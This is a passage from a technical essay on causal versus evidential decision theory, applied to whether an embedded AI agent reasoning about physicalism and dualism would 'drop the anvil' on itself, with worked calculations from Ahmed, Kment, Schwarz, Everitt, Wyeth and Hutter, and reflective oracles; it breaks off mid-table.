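Suzie cannot affect the distant past. Whatever it was like, raising her hand pays $9 more than lowering it, so CDT recommends raising it. If she thinks both columns are equally likely, CDT values raising at $4.50 and lowering at −$4.50. But if she raises her hand, then the past did not determine that she would lower it, so she loses $1. She therefore knows she will never win the $10 prize that makes raising her hand look attractive. If she lowers it, she wins $1, so EDT recommends lowering it.

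The cancellation argument includes a similar step. It keeps r fixed while the choice varies, so it gives weight to a case where the agent chooses to drop the anvil but its body doesn't. If physics guarantees that choices and movements match, that case is impossible, like Suzie's $10 outcome.

Ahmed considers the objection that the table is misleading because two of its four outcomes cannot happen. He replies that CDT itself requires Suzie to give those outcomes weight, because under CDT she must treat the past as independent of her act. Another objection is that Suzie's choice does affect the past if causes are defined by their usefulness for control. Ahmed replies that everything anyone does would then affect the distant past, which he finds incredible.

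A defender of CDT could also deny that Suzie is free, in which case CDT would give her no advice. Ahmed answers that any evidence for determinism would then be evidence that CDT doesn't apply to people. He also gives a version in which the laws involve chance. Suppose that if some fact about the past holds, raising her hand pays $3 and lowering it pays $1. If the fact doesn't hold, raising her hand loses $1 and lowering it loses $3. CDT again recommends raising her hand, because that leaves her $2 better off either way. But if the laws make the fact 20% likely given that she raises her hand and 80% likely given that she lowers it, she will lose $0.20 on average by raising it and win $0.20 on average by lowering it.

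Schwarz's blog post *Fixing the Past and the Laws* (2021) questions whether this case is a problem for CDT. If Billy works out who won by watching Suzie's hand, the payoffs depend on her act, and CDT also recommends lowering it. If the payoffs instead depend on the distant past, the case looks to Schwarz like Newcomb's problem, and he leans towards raising the hand.

He takes another of Ahmed's cases more seriously. Someone is confident that a certain deterministic theory is true and wants only to tell the truth. Raising their hand affirms the theory and lowering it denies the theory. They should surely raise it, but CDT appears to recommend the opposite:

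- Suppose the theory and the distant past together imply that the hand goes down. If the person raised it, the theory would be false and they would have affirmed a falsehood. Lowering it at least leaves a small chance of correctly denying the theory.
- Suppose they imply that the hand goes up. If the person lowered it, the theory would again be false and they would have been right to deny it.

Lowering the hand seems better in both cases, even though the person would then be denying something they firmly believe.

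Causal decision theorists have several replies. Cian Dorr argues that if the agent had acted differently, the laws would still have held and the past would have been slightly different. This gives the answer Ahmed wants in both cases, but Schwarz objects that lowering one's hand still wouldn't bring about the better past. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, blame the usual way of assessing "what if" claims, on which the laws would be different if the agent did something else. One of their remedies is to allow impossible worlds, in which the agent acts differently although the past and the laws are the same. Schwarz prefers to say there may be no fact about what the agent should do.

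Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, presents a conflict between the case of the believed theory and a commitment to take both boxes whenever that is causally better. Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, replies that a causal decision theorist need not evaluate the two problems in the way that creates this conflict.

Sandgren and Williamson also proposed ignoring any outcome that the agent is certain would break a law. Suzie would then ignore the $10 prize for raising her hand and the $10 loss for lowering it, which gives Ahmed's answer. Kment objects with a variant that includes yesterday's toss of a coin with a 40% chance of heads. Raising her hand wins $1 if the past determines that she lowers it or the coin landed heads. Lowering it wins $1 if the past determines that she lowers it and the coin landed tails. Both acts can now win or lose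 without breaking a law, so the proposal ignores no outcomes and recommends raising her hand. But if she raises it, she wins only if the coin landed heads, which has probability 0.4, while lowering it wins with probability 0.6. In *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Solomon doubts that the proposal can recommend taking both boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem, as Sandgren and Williamson intended.

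These cases don't show that CDT would make a physical agent drop the anvil. Suzie's payoffs depend on which act the past determined, but the anvil's effect does not. An agent that supposes it drops the anvil must also suppose that its machine breaks, whatever the past was like. With a credence of 0.70 in physicalism with control, CDT assigns a value of 3.30 to dropping the anvil and 10 to refraining.

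### Kment's weighted average

Kment's own solution combines CDT and EDT. The agent should hold fixed every fact that its decision does not causally affect, including the past and the laws. It should also evaluate each act on the assumption that those facts allow it. For an act a, let M be the proposition that the unaffected facts allow a, and let D be the proposition that they determine whether the agent does a. The value of the act is

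U(a) = P(D | M) × E(a | D) + P(not D | M) × C(a | not D)

where E is the act's expected value under EDT and C is its expected value under CDT. If Suzie is certain of determinism, only the first term matters and she lowers her hand. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that is certain that the unaffected facts determine its choice takes one box, and an agent that is certain they don't takes two. Kment's reason for assuming M is that an act has no objective value unless the facts allow it. He takes no position on whether M is necessary for free will.

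To apply the formula to the anvil, suppose the agent's credence in dualism is 0.30 and nothing determines its choice in advance if dualism is true. If physicalism is true, the agent is a deterministic machine that controls its body. It has a credence of 0.07 that it is a machine that will drop the anvil and 0.63 that it is a machine that won't.

1. Only dualism and the machine that drops are compatible with dropping. Their credences sum to 0.37, so P(D | M) is 0.07 / 0.37, or about 0.19.
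2. Given D, dropping is worth 0. Given not D, it is worth 11. The average is 0.81 × 11, or about 8.92.
3. Refraining is worth 10 either way, so the agent refrains.

If the credences in the two machines are instead 0.02 and 0.68, P(D | M) becomes 0.02 / 0.32 = 0.0625, and dropping is worth 0.9375 × 11, or about 10.31, so the agent drops the anvil. These are the credences from the three-way case, and the 0.68 again does not affect the decision, although this time the agent would have physical control.

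Perversely, the more confident the agent is that a machine like itself would leave the anvil alone, the less physicalism counts against dropping it. Kment could reply that if the agent is a machine that will refrain, it can't drop the anvil, so that possibility is irrelevant to what dropping it would be like. But if physicalism is true and this argument persuades the agent to drop the anvil, the agent was always a machine that would drop it. Once the agent notices that its reasoning favors dropping the anvil, it has grounds to raise the 0.02. If dualism stays at 0.30, any value above 0.03 would make the agent refrain.

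Kment accepts a similar result elsewhere. A random device selects which of three statements is true:

- with probability 0.6, a deterministic theory is true and the past determines that the agent will deny it;
- with probability 0.1, the theory is true and the past determines that the agent will affirm it;
- with probability 0.3, the theory is false and the agent's choice is undetermined.

The theory is 70% likely to be true. But the agent can affirm it only if one of the last two statements is true, and in that case the theory is true with probability 0.1 / 0.4 = 1/4. The agent can deny it only if the first or last statement is true, and in that case the theory is false with probability 0.3 / 0.9 = 1/3. Kment concludes that an agent that wants to tell the truth should deny the theory.

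On Kment's account, the values of acts can also jump suddenly. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% reliable predictor, suppose the agent thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. If the past gives one of the acts a chance of 0.9999, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If the past determines the act, the values become $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that the agent's credences, given that each act is possible, also change abruptly at that point, so the change in values is unsurprising.

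With the anvil, the same kind of jump can decide whether the agent survives. If the machine that was certain to refrain now has a 0.0001 chance of dropping the anvil, dropping is possible under every hypothesis. The 0.68 then counts in full, and the value of dropping falls from 10.31 to 0.30 × 11 = 3.30. Kment's reply explains why the jump occurs, but a robot's survival shouldn't depend on whether its circuits are very reliable or perfectly reliable.

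### Options without a physical description

These calculations all treat "drop the anvil" as one of the agent's options. Schwarz's *Objects of Choice* warns against treating bodily acts as options. Suppose someone thinks they might be an armless brain in a vat and very much hopes they are not. If "raise my arms" were an option, it would look attractive because nobody who raises their arms is an armless brain in a vat, but hoping to have arms is no reason to raise them.

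Schwarz argues that treating the options as decisions, such as deciding to raise one's arms, doesn't avoid the problem. A marksman chooses among thousands of slightly different ways to hold a rifle and could not describe the corresponding decisions. People can also be wrong about what they have decided or are able to decide.

He proposes that each decision an agent can make has a label in the agent's system of beliefs. The label is logically independent of every ordinary claim about the world and doesn't describe the decision, in physical terms or any others. The agent learns from experience what usually follows when it chooses that label. For example, a robot may give an 80% probability to moving left after it chooses a certain label and 20% to staying where it is. If it learns that the floor is slippery, it can change both figures to 50% without redefining its options.

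Schwarz limits this model to agents with full control over their decisions. He imagines a demon that will strike a person down if it detects that they are about to decide to turn left. The strike would prevent the decision, so the probability of a strike given that the person decides to turn left is 0. The demon therefore doesn't count as a reason against turning left under either CDT or EDT, although it obviously is one. In *Options for Decision Theory*, Mullen (2018) responds to doubts about one's ability to decide by treating options as claims about what would happen under certain conditions, instead of as actions.

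An agent with an anvil can use labels to compare all three control assumptions without first settling whether a choice is a physical event. Under outside control and physical control, the "drop" label usually leads to a falling anvil and the "refrain" label usually doesn't. Under no control, the chance of a falling anvil is the same after either label. Schwarz suggests that labels might also explain why people feel that their choices are interventions that ordinary physical laws don't govern. If so, a purely physical agent could have the same feeling, so the feeling would be poor evidence for dualism.

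The agent can test its control without going near the anvil. Suppose that in the three-way case it chooses ten times which hand to move, and the chosen hand moves each time. Both kinds of control predict this, but if the agent has no control and either hand is equally likely to move, the probability is only 1/1024. Its credence in no control falls from 0.68 to about 0.002. The test doesn't distinguish outside control from physical control, so the other two credences rise in the same proportion, dualism from 0.30 to about 0.94 and physicalism with control from 0.02 to about 0.06. The advantage of dropping the anvil increases from 0.10 to about 0.31. The agent has mistaken its control of its hands for strong evidence that its mind is separate from its body, because it began by assuming that physicalism almost certainly meant no control.

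## Choosing a rule for combining the hypotheses

From here on, we assume that the agent's choice moves its body under either hypothesis, so if it chooses to drop the anvil, the anvil falls. The agent then has two predictions about what it will experience next and needs a rule for combining them. It could average them, weighting each by its credence in that hypothesis, but it also has to decide whether its own acts can change those credences. If it starts with a credence of 0.5 in each hypothesis, that decision alone can determine whether it drops the anvil.

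### Two ways to weight the hypotheses

*Percept-scored mixing* changes the weights only when percepts arrive. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) gives the standard formula. If w(ν) is the initial weight of hypothesis ν, the mixture assigns a series of percepts the probability

ξ(e_1 … e_t || a_1 … a_t) = Σ w(ν) × ν(e_1 … e_t || a_1 … a_t)

The agent's acts appear only as inputs. After t steps, the weight of ν is proportional to ν's term in the sum, so an act alone never changes that weight. AIXI weights its environments this way.

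*Act-conditioned mixing* starts from hypotheses in joint form, which predict acts as well as percepts. Meulemans and colleagues update the weights twice at each step. Let h be the history so far and ρ the prediction of the whole mixture:

1. For the act a, w(ν | h a) = w(ν | h) × ν(a | h) / ρ(a | h).
2. For the percept e, w(ν | h a e) = w(ν | h a) × ν(e | h a) / ρ(e | h a).

The update for the percept works as it does in percept-scored mixing. The update for the act is new, and it raises the weight of any hypothesis that gave the act a higher probability than the mixture did. Because the act update comes before the percept, it also affects the choice. The agent judges each act using the weights it would have after learning that it had performed that act, which makes this a form of evidential decision theory (EDT).

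### The anvil under each rule

Under percept-scored mixing, dropping the anvil is worth 11(1 − p), where p is the agent's credence in physicalism. The threshold above which the agent refrains is still 1/11, or 9.1%. If p is 0.5, dropping is worth 5.50 and the agent refrains.

Act-conditioned mixing needs two more numbers, the probabilities that each hypothesis gives to the act. Suppose that dualism gives dropping a probability of 0.5, because it offers no reason to expect one choice over the other. Physicalism gives it 0.01, because machines that are inclined to smash themselves don't last long. If p is 0.5, the calculation goes as follows:

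1. The probability that physicalism is true and the agent drops the anvil is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. For dualism it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
2. Given that the agent drops the anvil, its credence in physicalism is therefore 0.005 / 0.255, or about 2%.
3. Dropping is worth 0.98 × 11, or about 10.78. Refraining is worth 10, so the agent drops the anvil.

More generally, let D be the probability of dropping the anvil under dualism and P the probability under physicalism. The agent drops the anvil if p, its probability that physicalism is true, is below D / (D + 10P). The 10 appears because the agent risks losing 10 to gain 1. With D = 0.5 and P = 0.01, the threshold is 5/6, so an agent that is 80% sure of physicalism would still drop the anvil.

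The table keeps D at 0.5 and varies P.

| Probability of dropping under physicalism | Credence in physicalism given dropping, starting from 50% | Agent drops if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 98.0% |
| 0.01 | 2.0% | 83.3% |
| 0.05 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 9.1% |
| 0.9 | 64.3% | 5.3% |

When dropping is equally probable under both hypotheses, it is not evidence for either, and the percept-scored threshold applies. When dropping is rare under physicalism, the agent in effect reasons that a machine would almost never do this, so an agent that does is probably not a machine. The agent therefore treats a self-destructive act as evidence that it has a mind the act cannot destroy.

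Designers who try to make their robots more careful around anvils can therefore make such a robot more willing to drop one. If the robot learns that physical robots are now more careful, P falls and the threshold rises. If P fell to zero, the robot would drop the anvil at any credence in physicalism short of certainty. Kment's weighted average had a similar flaw.

The last row shows the effect in reverse, using a hypothetical case in which a common fault makes physical minds reach for anvils, so P is 0.9. Dropping is now evidence of physicalism. Under percept-scored mixing, an agent with p = 0.07 would drop the anvil, because dropping would be worth 10.23. Under act-conditioned mixing, its credence in physicalism given that it drops the anvil is about 12%, so dropping is worth only 9.69 and it refrains. Act-conditioned mixing can therefore make an agent more cautious or more reckless, depending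 on which hypothesis makes the act more likely.

The cautious version matches the toxoplasmosis problem, which Everitt and colleagues use to test EDT. A parasite makes its hosts ill and fond of cats. An agent must decide whether to pet a kitten, which is pleasant and harmless but more common among people with the parasite. EDT recommends not petting the kitten, because doing so would be evidence that the agent has the parasite. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends petting it, because doing so cannot give anyone the parasite.

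With P at 0.01, the anvil case is like the toxoplasmosis problem, except that the act is good news instead of bad. The agent drops the anvil because doing so is evidence that its mind is separate from its body. But dropping it doesn't make the mind any more separate, just as refusing a kitten doesn't cure toxoplasmosis. An agent that reasons this way loses a moment's pleasure in the toxoplasmosis problem, but here it can lose everything.

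### Can an agent learn from its own acts?

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) argues that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". In its example, there are two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. Somebody builds a probabilistic model from records of the expert's choices, and an agent that doesn't know where the prize is then uses the model to choose a box.

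The model gives each box a probability of 0.5, so the agent picks one at random, say box 1. In the records, everyone who opened box 1 found the prize. If the agent treats its own choice as evidence, it becomes certain that it will win, whichever box it picks, but its real chance is 0.5. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*. They score the prize as +1 and the frog as −1, so the agent expects to score 1 when the true average is 0. It would therefore turn down an offer of 0.5 to leave both boxes shut.

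The cause is a hidden fact, the location of the prize, that influenced the expert's choice but not the agent's. The remedy is to treat the agent's act as an intervention, which removes the probability of the act from the update:

| | Weight of hypothesis θ after act a and percept o |
|---|---|
| Act counted as evidence | proportional to P(θ) × P(a given θ) × P(o given θ and a) |
| Act treated as an intervention | proportional to P(θ) × P(o given θ and a) |

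The lower formula is percept-scored mixing, which returns the agent's chance of winning to 0.5. The agent also needs this rule when the expert sometimes makes mistakes. If the expert were right 90% of the time, an agent that counted its act as evidence would expect to win with probability 0.9.

The hypotheses about the anvil describe the agent itself, whereas the model of the boxes describes somebody else, who knew something the agent does not. If physicalism is true, the agent's circuits produce its choice. Everitt and colleagues give the reply that a defender of EDT would make, which is that an act more likely in some hidden states than in others should inform the agent about those states, whatever causes what. So the charge of delusion is justified only if the hidden fact had no influence on the choice.

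Hoang's *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) also defends counting one's act as evidence. Hoang objects that the do-operator, the formal device for interventions, is an addition to Bayesian reasoning and requires a causal model. He divides an agent into an epistemic system, which assigns probabilities, and a decision system, which acts. The epistemic system predicts the decision as it would any other event. It has to give every act a positive probability, which Hoang finds reasonable because the decision system might change after it is last inspected and before it acts.

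Yet his analysis of Newcomb's problem shows that an act may provide no evidence to an agent that knows itself well. In his version, the predictor works out a probability ω that the agent will take one box, then puts the large prize in the opaque box with probability ω. If the agent knows everything about itself that the predictor knows, it can work out ω too. It then learns nothing more about the box from its choice, and should take both. Counting the act as evidence favours taking one box only if the predictor knows much more about the agent than the agent does.

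The same reasoning applies to an agent that has already noticed a strong temptation to drop the anvil. If the temptation is what distinguishes separate minds from physical ones, the agent got its evidence when it noticed the temptation, and giving in gives it no further evidence. The figures of 0.5 and 0.01 should describe what each hypothesis predicts given everything the agent knows about itself. They can differ only if the agent still doesn't know something relevant to its choice.

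Hoang also proves that no agent that is unsure of its own decision can guarantee that it will choose the option it would itself rate as best. He imagines n boxes and a predictor that knows how likely the agent thinks it is to pick each one. The predictor puts the only reward in the first box to which the agent gives a probability of 1/n or less. The agent is then at least 1 − 1/n sure that it will pick a losing box, or at least 50% sure if there are two boxes. The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, because none of AIXI's environments can make the reward depend on how confident it is about its next act. Nor does it apply to the anvil case, since the anvil does the same damage however confident the agent was.

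### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter study what happens when an agent like AIXI counts its acts as evidence. *Joint AIXI* begins with ξ_U, a mixture of all lower semicomputable joint hypotheses. It applies the function env, which keeps the predictions of percepts and discards those of acts, to the mixture as a whole. It then follows the best policy for the resulting environment, env(ξ_U), which Wyeth and Hutter write as ξ^U. When this agent considers an act a after history h, each hypothesis has the weight

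w(ν) × ν(h a) / ξ_U(h a)

The agent's acts therefore control the weights, and the hypotheses under which those acts were most probable get the most weight. Wyeth and Hutter classify this as a form of EDT. They call it somewhat short-sighted because joint AIXI plans ahead but doesn't treat its planned future acts as evidence.

They also define a mixture that they consider arguably more natural, ξ^env(U). It applies env to each hypothesis separately and only then adds them up:

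ξ^env(U)(e || a) = Σ w(ν) × env(ν)(e || a)

This construction removes each hypothesis's predictions about acts before the weighting begins, so only percepts can change the weights. The two constructions use the same hypotheses and initial weights and differ only in the order of the operations, but this difference reverses the decision about the anvil. With p = 0.5 and the earlier figures, an agent puts the chance that the anvil destroys its mind at 2% if it mixes first and then converts, and at 50% if it converts first and then mixes.

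Wyeth and Hutter show that ξ^env(U) *dominates* both ξ^U and AIXI's own mixture, meaning that for some fixed positive number c, it gives any series of percepts at least c times the probability that either of them does. However long the agent lives, the evidence against ξ^env(U) relative to either of them therefore never exceeds a fixed limit. Dominance holds because the class of joint hypotheses includes both ξ_U and AIXI's mixture paired with a suitable policy, and each becomes a term in the sum after conversion.

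As a result, ξ^env(U) seems to give some weight to both EDT and CDT, and to change those weights in the way CDT approves of. It is slightly less safe than the simple percept-scored rule, because one of its hypotheses is itself an act-conditioned mixture. Suppose an agent gives weight x to a hypothesis that puts the chance of destruction at 2%, and the rest to one that puts it at 50%. It will drop the anvil if x is above about 0.85, but only percepts can raise x to that level, not the agent's own acts.

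Meulemans and colleagues likewise point out that splitting each hypothesis before mixing generally produces a different agent. One can always make a percept-scored agent behave like an act-conditioned one by giving it a single hypothesis, the finished mixture after conversion. But that agent would be certain about its environment and, with only one hypothesis to pick from, could not explore by Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random in proportion to its weight and acting for a while as if it were true.

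### When the two rules agree

The difference between the rules disappears if the agent's beliefs about its policy and its beliefs about its environment are independent. Let each pair of a policy π and an environment ν have the weight ω(π) × w(ν). The probability that the agent performs act a and then receives percept e is

Σ ω(π) w(ν) π(a) ν(e | a) = [Σ ω(π) π(a)] × [Σ w(ν) ν(e | a)]

To count the act as evidence, the agent divides this product by the probability of a. If the environments' weights sum to 1, that probability equals the left-hand bracket, so the two cancel and leave the right-hand bracket, which is the percept-scored prediction. This is why env turns Wyeth and Hutter's mixture of independent pairs back into AIXI's mixture.

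In the anvil case, suppose an agent has one of two habits. It drops anvils with probability 0.01 if it has the careful habit and 0.5 if it has the indifferent one.

| How often the careful habit occurs | Probability of dropping | Agent drops if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time under either hypothesis | 0.255 under both | 9.1% |
| 90% under physicalism, 10% under dualism | 0.059 and 0.451 | 43.3% |
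| Always under physicalism, never under dualism | 0.01 and 0.5 | 83.3% |

In the top row, the agent might learn from its acts which habit it has, but the habit is no evidence about what kind of mind it has. The other thresholds are higher because the agent believes that habits and kinds of mind are correlated.

A designer could build in the assumption that an agent's policy and environment are independent. According to Wyeth and Hutter, Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own policy as well as its environment, makes this assumption and so is less general than joint AIXI. But independence conflicts with a preference for simple hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if an agent gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, its policy and environment always carry some information about each other. A universe with similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with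 dissimilar agents, because the same code can describe several of them.

An agent that weights whole universes by simplicity therefore can't treat its acts as completely uninformative. But the theorem guarantees only that its acts carry some information, not that the information is about whether minds are separate from bodies, or that there is enough of it to move the threshold from 9% to 83%.

### Past acts and planned acts

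So far the agent has counted either all of its acts as evidence or none of them. There are intermediate options, because it could treat acts it has already performed differently from the act it is considering. Everitt and colleagues define three rules for agents that make a series of decisions. Each uses a model μ with a hidden state s, which contains whatever the agent cannot observe about itself. All three predict the next percept by averaging over the possible hidden states, and they differ in the credences they use:

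| Rule | Credence in hidden state s | Acts that count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential causal | μ(s given h) | Past acts |
| Action-evidential | μ(s given h and a) | Past acts and the act under consideration |
| Policy-evidential | μ(s given h and π) | Past acts, the act under consideration and all acts planned for later |

The agent adds up the expected utility of its percepts until the end of a fixed lifetime and follows the policy with the highest total. Everitt and colleagues prove that the causal rule has no separate policy version. Interventions provide no evidence about the hidden state, so intervening on the whole future policy gives the same prediction for the next percept as intervening on the next act.

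The causal rule differs from percept-scored mixing because the history h includes past acts. Under Everitt and colleagues' version, an agent ignores only the evidence from the act it is about to choose. Meulemans and colleagues instead describe the causal approach as updating on percepts alone, and Ortega and colleagues likewise treat past acts as interventions.

To see the difference, suppose a robot with p = 0.5 has already walked past the anvil three times and left it alone. Each time, physicalism gave that choice a probability of 0.99 and dualism gave it 0.5. The robot now considers dropping the anvil:

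| Rule | Credence in physicalism if it drops the anvil | Value of dropping |
|---|---|---|
| Percept-scored | 50% | 5.50 |
| Sequential causal | 89% | 1.26 |
| Action-evidential | 13% | 9.52 |

The robot refrains under all three rules. Without its history of restraint, the action-evidential rule would have given a value of 10.78, and the robot would have dropped the anvil. Two earlier refusals would have lowered the value only to 10.20, which is not enough to prevent the drop. Past restraint protects an agent that counts its acts as evidence, but the agent needs another reason to refrain the first few times.

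There is a good argument for counting past acts as evidence. The robot with the hammer could learn nothing about its mind from its pictures, but it could learn something from its knocks. Suppose it began with equal credences and assumed that a separate mind would knock 10% of the time. After two knocks and two blurred pictures, its credence in physicalism would be 87.5% under the causal rule and still 50% under percept-scored mixing. However, if it assumed that a separate mind would knock half the time, the causal rule would give 22%. What an agent can learn from its past acts therefore depends on the policy it attributes to dualism.

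Everitt and colleagues' rules give three different answers in a sequential version of the toxoplasmosis problem. The agent may meet a kitten later, but it can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it safely.

- Under the causal rule, the agent sees the doctor, and it pets a kitten if it meets one.
- Under the action-evidential rule, the agent also sees the doctor, because it has not yet had to decide about a kitten and so has no evidence that it is healthy. It would not pet the kitten.
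- Under the policy-evidential rule, the agent doesn't see the doctor. It already plans to leave any kitten alone, and it treats the plan as evidence that it has no parasite.

The patient who skips a medical test because of a resolution about kittens is hard to defend. An agent planning what to do with an anvil could make the same mistake. Suppose it has a 50% chance of finding an anvil tomorrow and plans to drop it if it does. The probability that it acts as planned is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505 if physicalism is true, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 if dualism is true. Under the policy-evidential rule, its credence in physicalism falls today from 50% to about 40%, before it has seen an anvil. It would then pay about a fifth less for something that benefits it only if physicalism is true.

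Everitt and colleagues consider whether an agent could abuse this rule by planning to do something very unlikely whenever it rains, so as to make rain less likely. They answer that most such plans fail, because the agent would have no reason to carry them out once it was raining. That safeguard doesn't work here, because an agent that finds an anvil tomorrow will calculate that dropping it is worth 10.78 and will carry out its plan.

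### Which rule wins?

Everitt and colleagues propose judging the rules by how much utility they produce, however strange the decisions look. By that standard, each rule sometimes does worse than an alternative.

CDT loses in Newcomb's problem, including a version in which the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction to sign a contract that will cost it a further $2,000 if it takes both boxes. Under either evidential rule, the agent knows it will take one box anyway, so it doesn't sign, and with a reliable predictor it gets $1,000,000. Under the causal rule, the agent knows it will be tempted to take both, so it signs, takes one box and ends up with $700,000.

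EDT loses in the toxoplasmosis problems, and it can also make an agent avoid free information. In another version of Newcomb's problem, the agent may look inside the opaque box before it chooses. An evidential agent refuses to look because it would take both boxes once it knew the contents. A causal agent is indifferent. A rule that can lead an agent to avoid information is worrying when the agent needs to find out what it is.

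Meulemans and colleagues choose the action-evidential rule for two reasons. First, it helps similar agents cooperate. Suppose two copies of one program play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Each copy will cooperate if it treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose. Second, the rule fits current machine-learning models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow for interventions. Neither reason applies to the anvil, because there is no other player and how easy a rule is to compute doesn't show whether it correctly predicts what will survive the fall.

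The causal rule has a weakness too, because its advice depends on what the modeller puts in the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues show that one can merge all the hidden states into one without changing the probability of any act or percept. The evidential rules then recommend the same acts as before, but the causal rule may not, since with a single hidden state it agrees with the action-evidential rule. For example, if a model leaves out what minds are and records only that darkness follows 2% of dropped anvils, an agent using it would drop the anvil under the causal rule too. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding what belongs in the hidden state.

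In the anvil case, the hidden state should include whether the agent's mind is separate from its body, but someone has to add it to the model. Ortega and colleagues warn that an agent that models only acts and observations, without the hidden causes behind them, cannot work out what an intervention would do.

One can apply the test of winning to the anvil by imagining 1,000 agents, each with p = 0.5. The mind is separate from the body in 500 of them and physical in the other 500. If they follow the act-conditioned rule with the earlier figures, they all calculate that dropping the anvil is worth 10.78 and drop it. The physical agents get 0 and the others get 11, for an average of 5.50. If they had followed the percept-scored rule, they would each have refrained and received 10.

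A thousand agents who take one box in Newcomb's problem do better because the predictor puts money in their boxes in response to how they choose. Nothing responds in this way to how agents choose about the anvil, so the number of physical minds is 500 whichever rule they follow.

A defender of EDT can reply that the figures are wrong. An agent that knows which rule it follows should expect to drop the anvil whether or not its mind is physical. P should then be as high as D, which brings the threshold back to 9.1%, so an agent with p = 0.5 refrains. This is a good reply, but it relies on the agent's hypotheses predicting its choices correctly. In this example, the probability of dropping under physicalism was 0.01, yet all 500 physical agents dropped the anvil.

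## Letting the hypotheses predict the agent's own choices

Act-conditioned mixing needs accurate predictions of the agent's own acts, which the 500 physical agents did not have. An agent might get such predictions from a record of its past acts, or from hypotheses that predict its reasoning.

### Learning from past refusals

The robot refrained on the fourth occasion because it had already left an anvil alone three times; two refusals would not have been enough. The agent refrains once the odds of physicalism against dualism pass 5 to 1, which is equivalent to the earlier threshold of 5/6. With p at 0.5, the odds start at 1 to 1, and each refusal multiplies them by 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98. Two refusals bring them to 3.92 and three to 7.76.

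The less likely dropping is under physicalism, the longer the record of refusals has to be. One refusal would be enough if the probability of dropping were 0.05, but the agent would need six if it were 0.001.

But an agent that reasons this way would have dropped the first anvil it met, so something else must have caused the refusals. Perhaps its designers bolted the anvil to the floor for three days. If the agent knows about the bolts, both hypotheses gave "leaves the anvil alone" a probability of 1 each day, so the odds are still 1 to 1. When the designers remove the bolts on the fourth day, the agent drops the anvil. The record of refusals protects the agent only if it wrongly believes that it could have dropped the anvil and chose not to.

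The same problem arises if the agent used to follow a more cautious rule, such as percept-scored mixing. That rule recommends refraining at p = 0.5 whatever the agent's mind is made of. An agent that remembers following the rule can use it to explain its restraint, and that explanation works equally well under dualism.

### A prediction that changes what it predicts

Under physicalism the agent is a machine that follows a decision rule, so a good physicalist hypothesis should predict that it will usually do what the rule recommends. Suppose this hypothesis gives the recommended act a probability of 0.99 and leaves 0.01 for slips. Dualism still gives each act 0.5, because it includes no account of how a separate mind chooses. With p at 0.5, the agent can try each recommendation in turn:

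1. If the rule recommends dropping, physicalism gives dropping a probability of 0.99. The agent's credence in physicalism, given that it drops the anvil, is 0.495 / 0.745, or about 66%. Dropping is worth 3.69, so the rule recommends refraining.
2. If the rule recommends refraining, physicalism gives dropping a probability of 0.01. Dropping is worth 10.78, so the rule recommends dropping.

Each prediction becomes false once the agent takes it into account, but a prediction between the two can remain true. If P is the probability of dropping under physicalism, dropping is worth 11 × 0.5 / (0.5 + P), which equals 10 when P is 0.05. Both acts are then equally good, so the agent can choose at random without breaking its rule. To make the prediction true, it has to choose dropping about 4.1% of the time, and slips bring the total to 5%.

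The stable probability depends on the agent's credence in physicalism:

| Credence in physicalism | Stable probability of dropping under physicalism |
|---|---|
| 4% | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.45 |
| 20% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.05 |
| 80% | 0.0125 |
| Above 83.3% | 0.01 |

At p = 0.5, consistent self-prediction does much better than the original figures, under which every physical agent destroyed itself, but worse than percept-scored mixing, under which none did. If the physical agent refrains, it has also refused without being forced to. The odds of physicalism rise to 1.9, and the stable probability of dropping the anvil falls to about 2.6% at the second anvil and 1.4% at the third. If each meeting is treated as a separate decision, about 8.8% of physical agents have dropped an anvil by the end of the third meeting. From the fourth meeting on, the survivors refrain, apart from slips.

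The cycle arises because only one hypothesis predicts the agent's reasoning. A separate mind that followed the same rule would reach the same recommendation, so dualism could predict the act just as well. Dropping would then be worth 5.50, as it is under percept-scored mixing, and the agent would refrain. A designer could therefore remove most of the danger by pairing dualism with the agent's actual decision rule. Some dualists would object that a separate mind need not follow any rule a program can predict, but that is a weak reason to settle on exactly 0.5.

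### How a reflective oracle finds the stable prediction

A probability of 0.05 is a *fixed point*, a prediction that stays correct when the agent uses it. The agent can't always find a fixed point by simulating itself, because the simulated agent might have to run the same simulation, and so on forever.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows how an idealised oracle avoids the loop. A program asks the oracle whether some program M, which can consult the same oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than q. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above q and no if it is below, but if the probability is exactly q, it may answer at random, with any odds.

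They illustrate this with a program that behaves like the liar paradox. It queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.5, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. A definite answer either way would therefore be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, the one case in which the oracle may answer at random.

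The choice between two acts can be put as a question of this kind. First divide the anvil payoffs by 11, so that they lie between 0 and 1. Then let E be a program that outputs 1 with probability

(value of dropping − value of refraining + 1) / 2

The agent drops the anvil if the oracle says that this probability is greater than 0.5.

| Physicalist prediction of dropping | Scaled value of dropping | Probability that E outputs 1 | Oracle's answer |
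|---|---|---|---|
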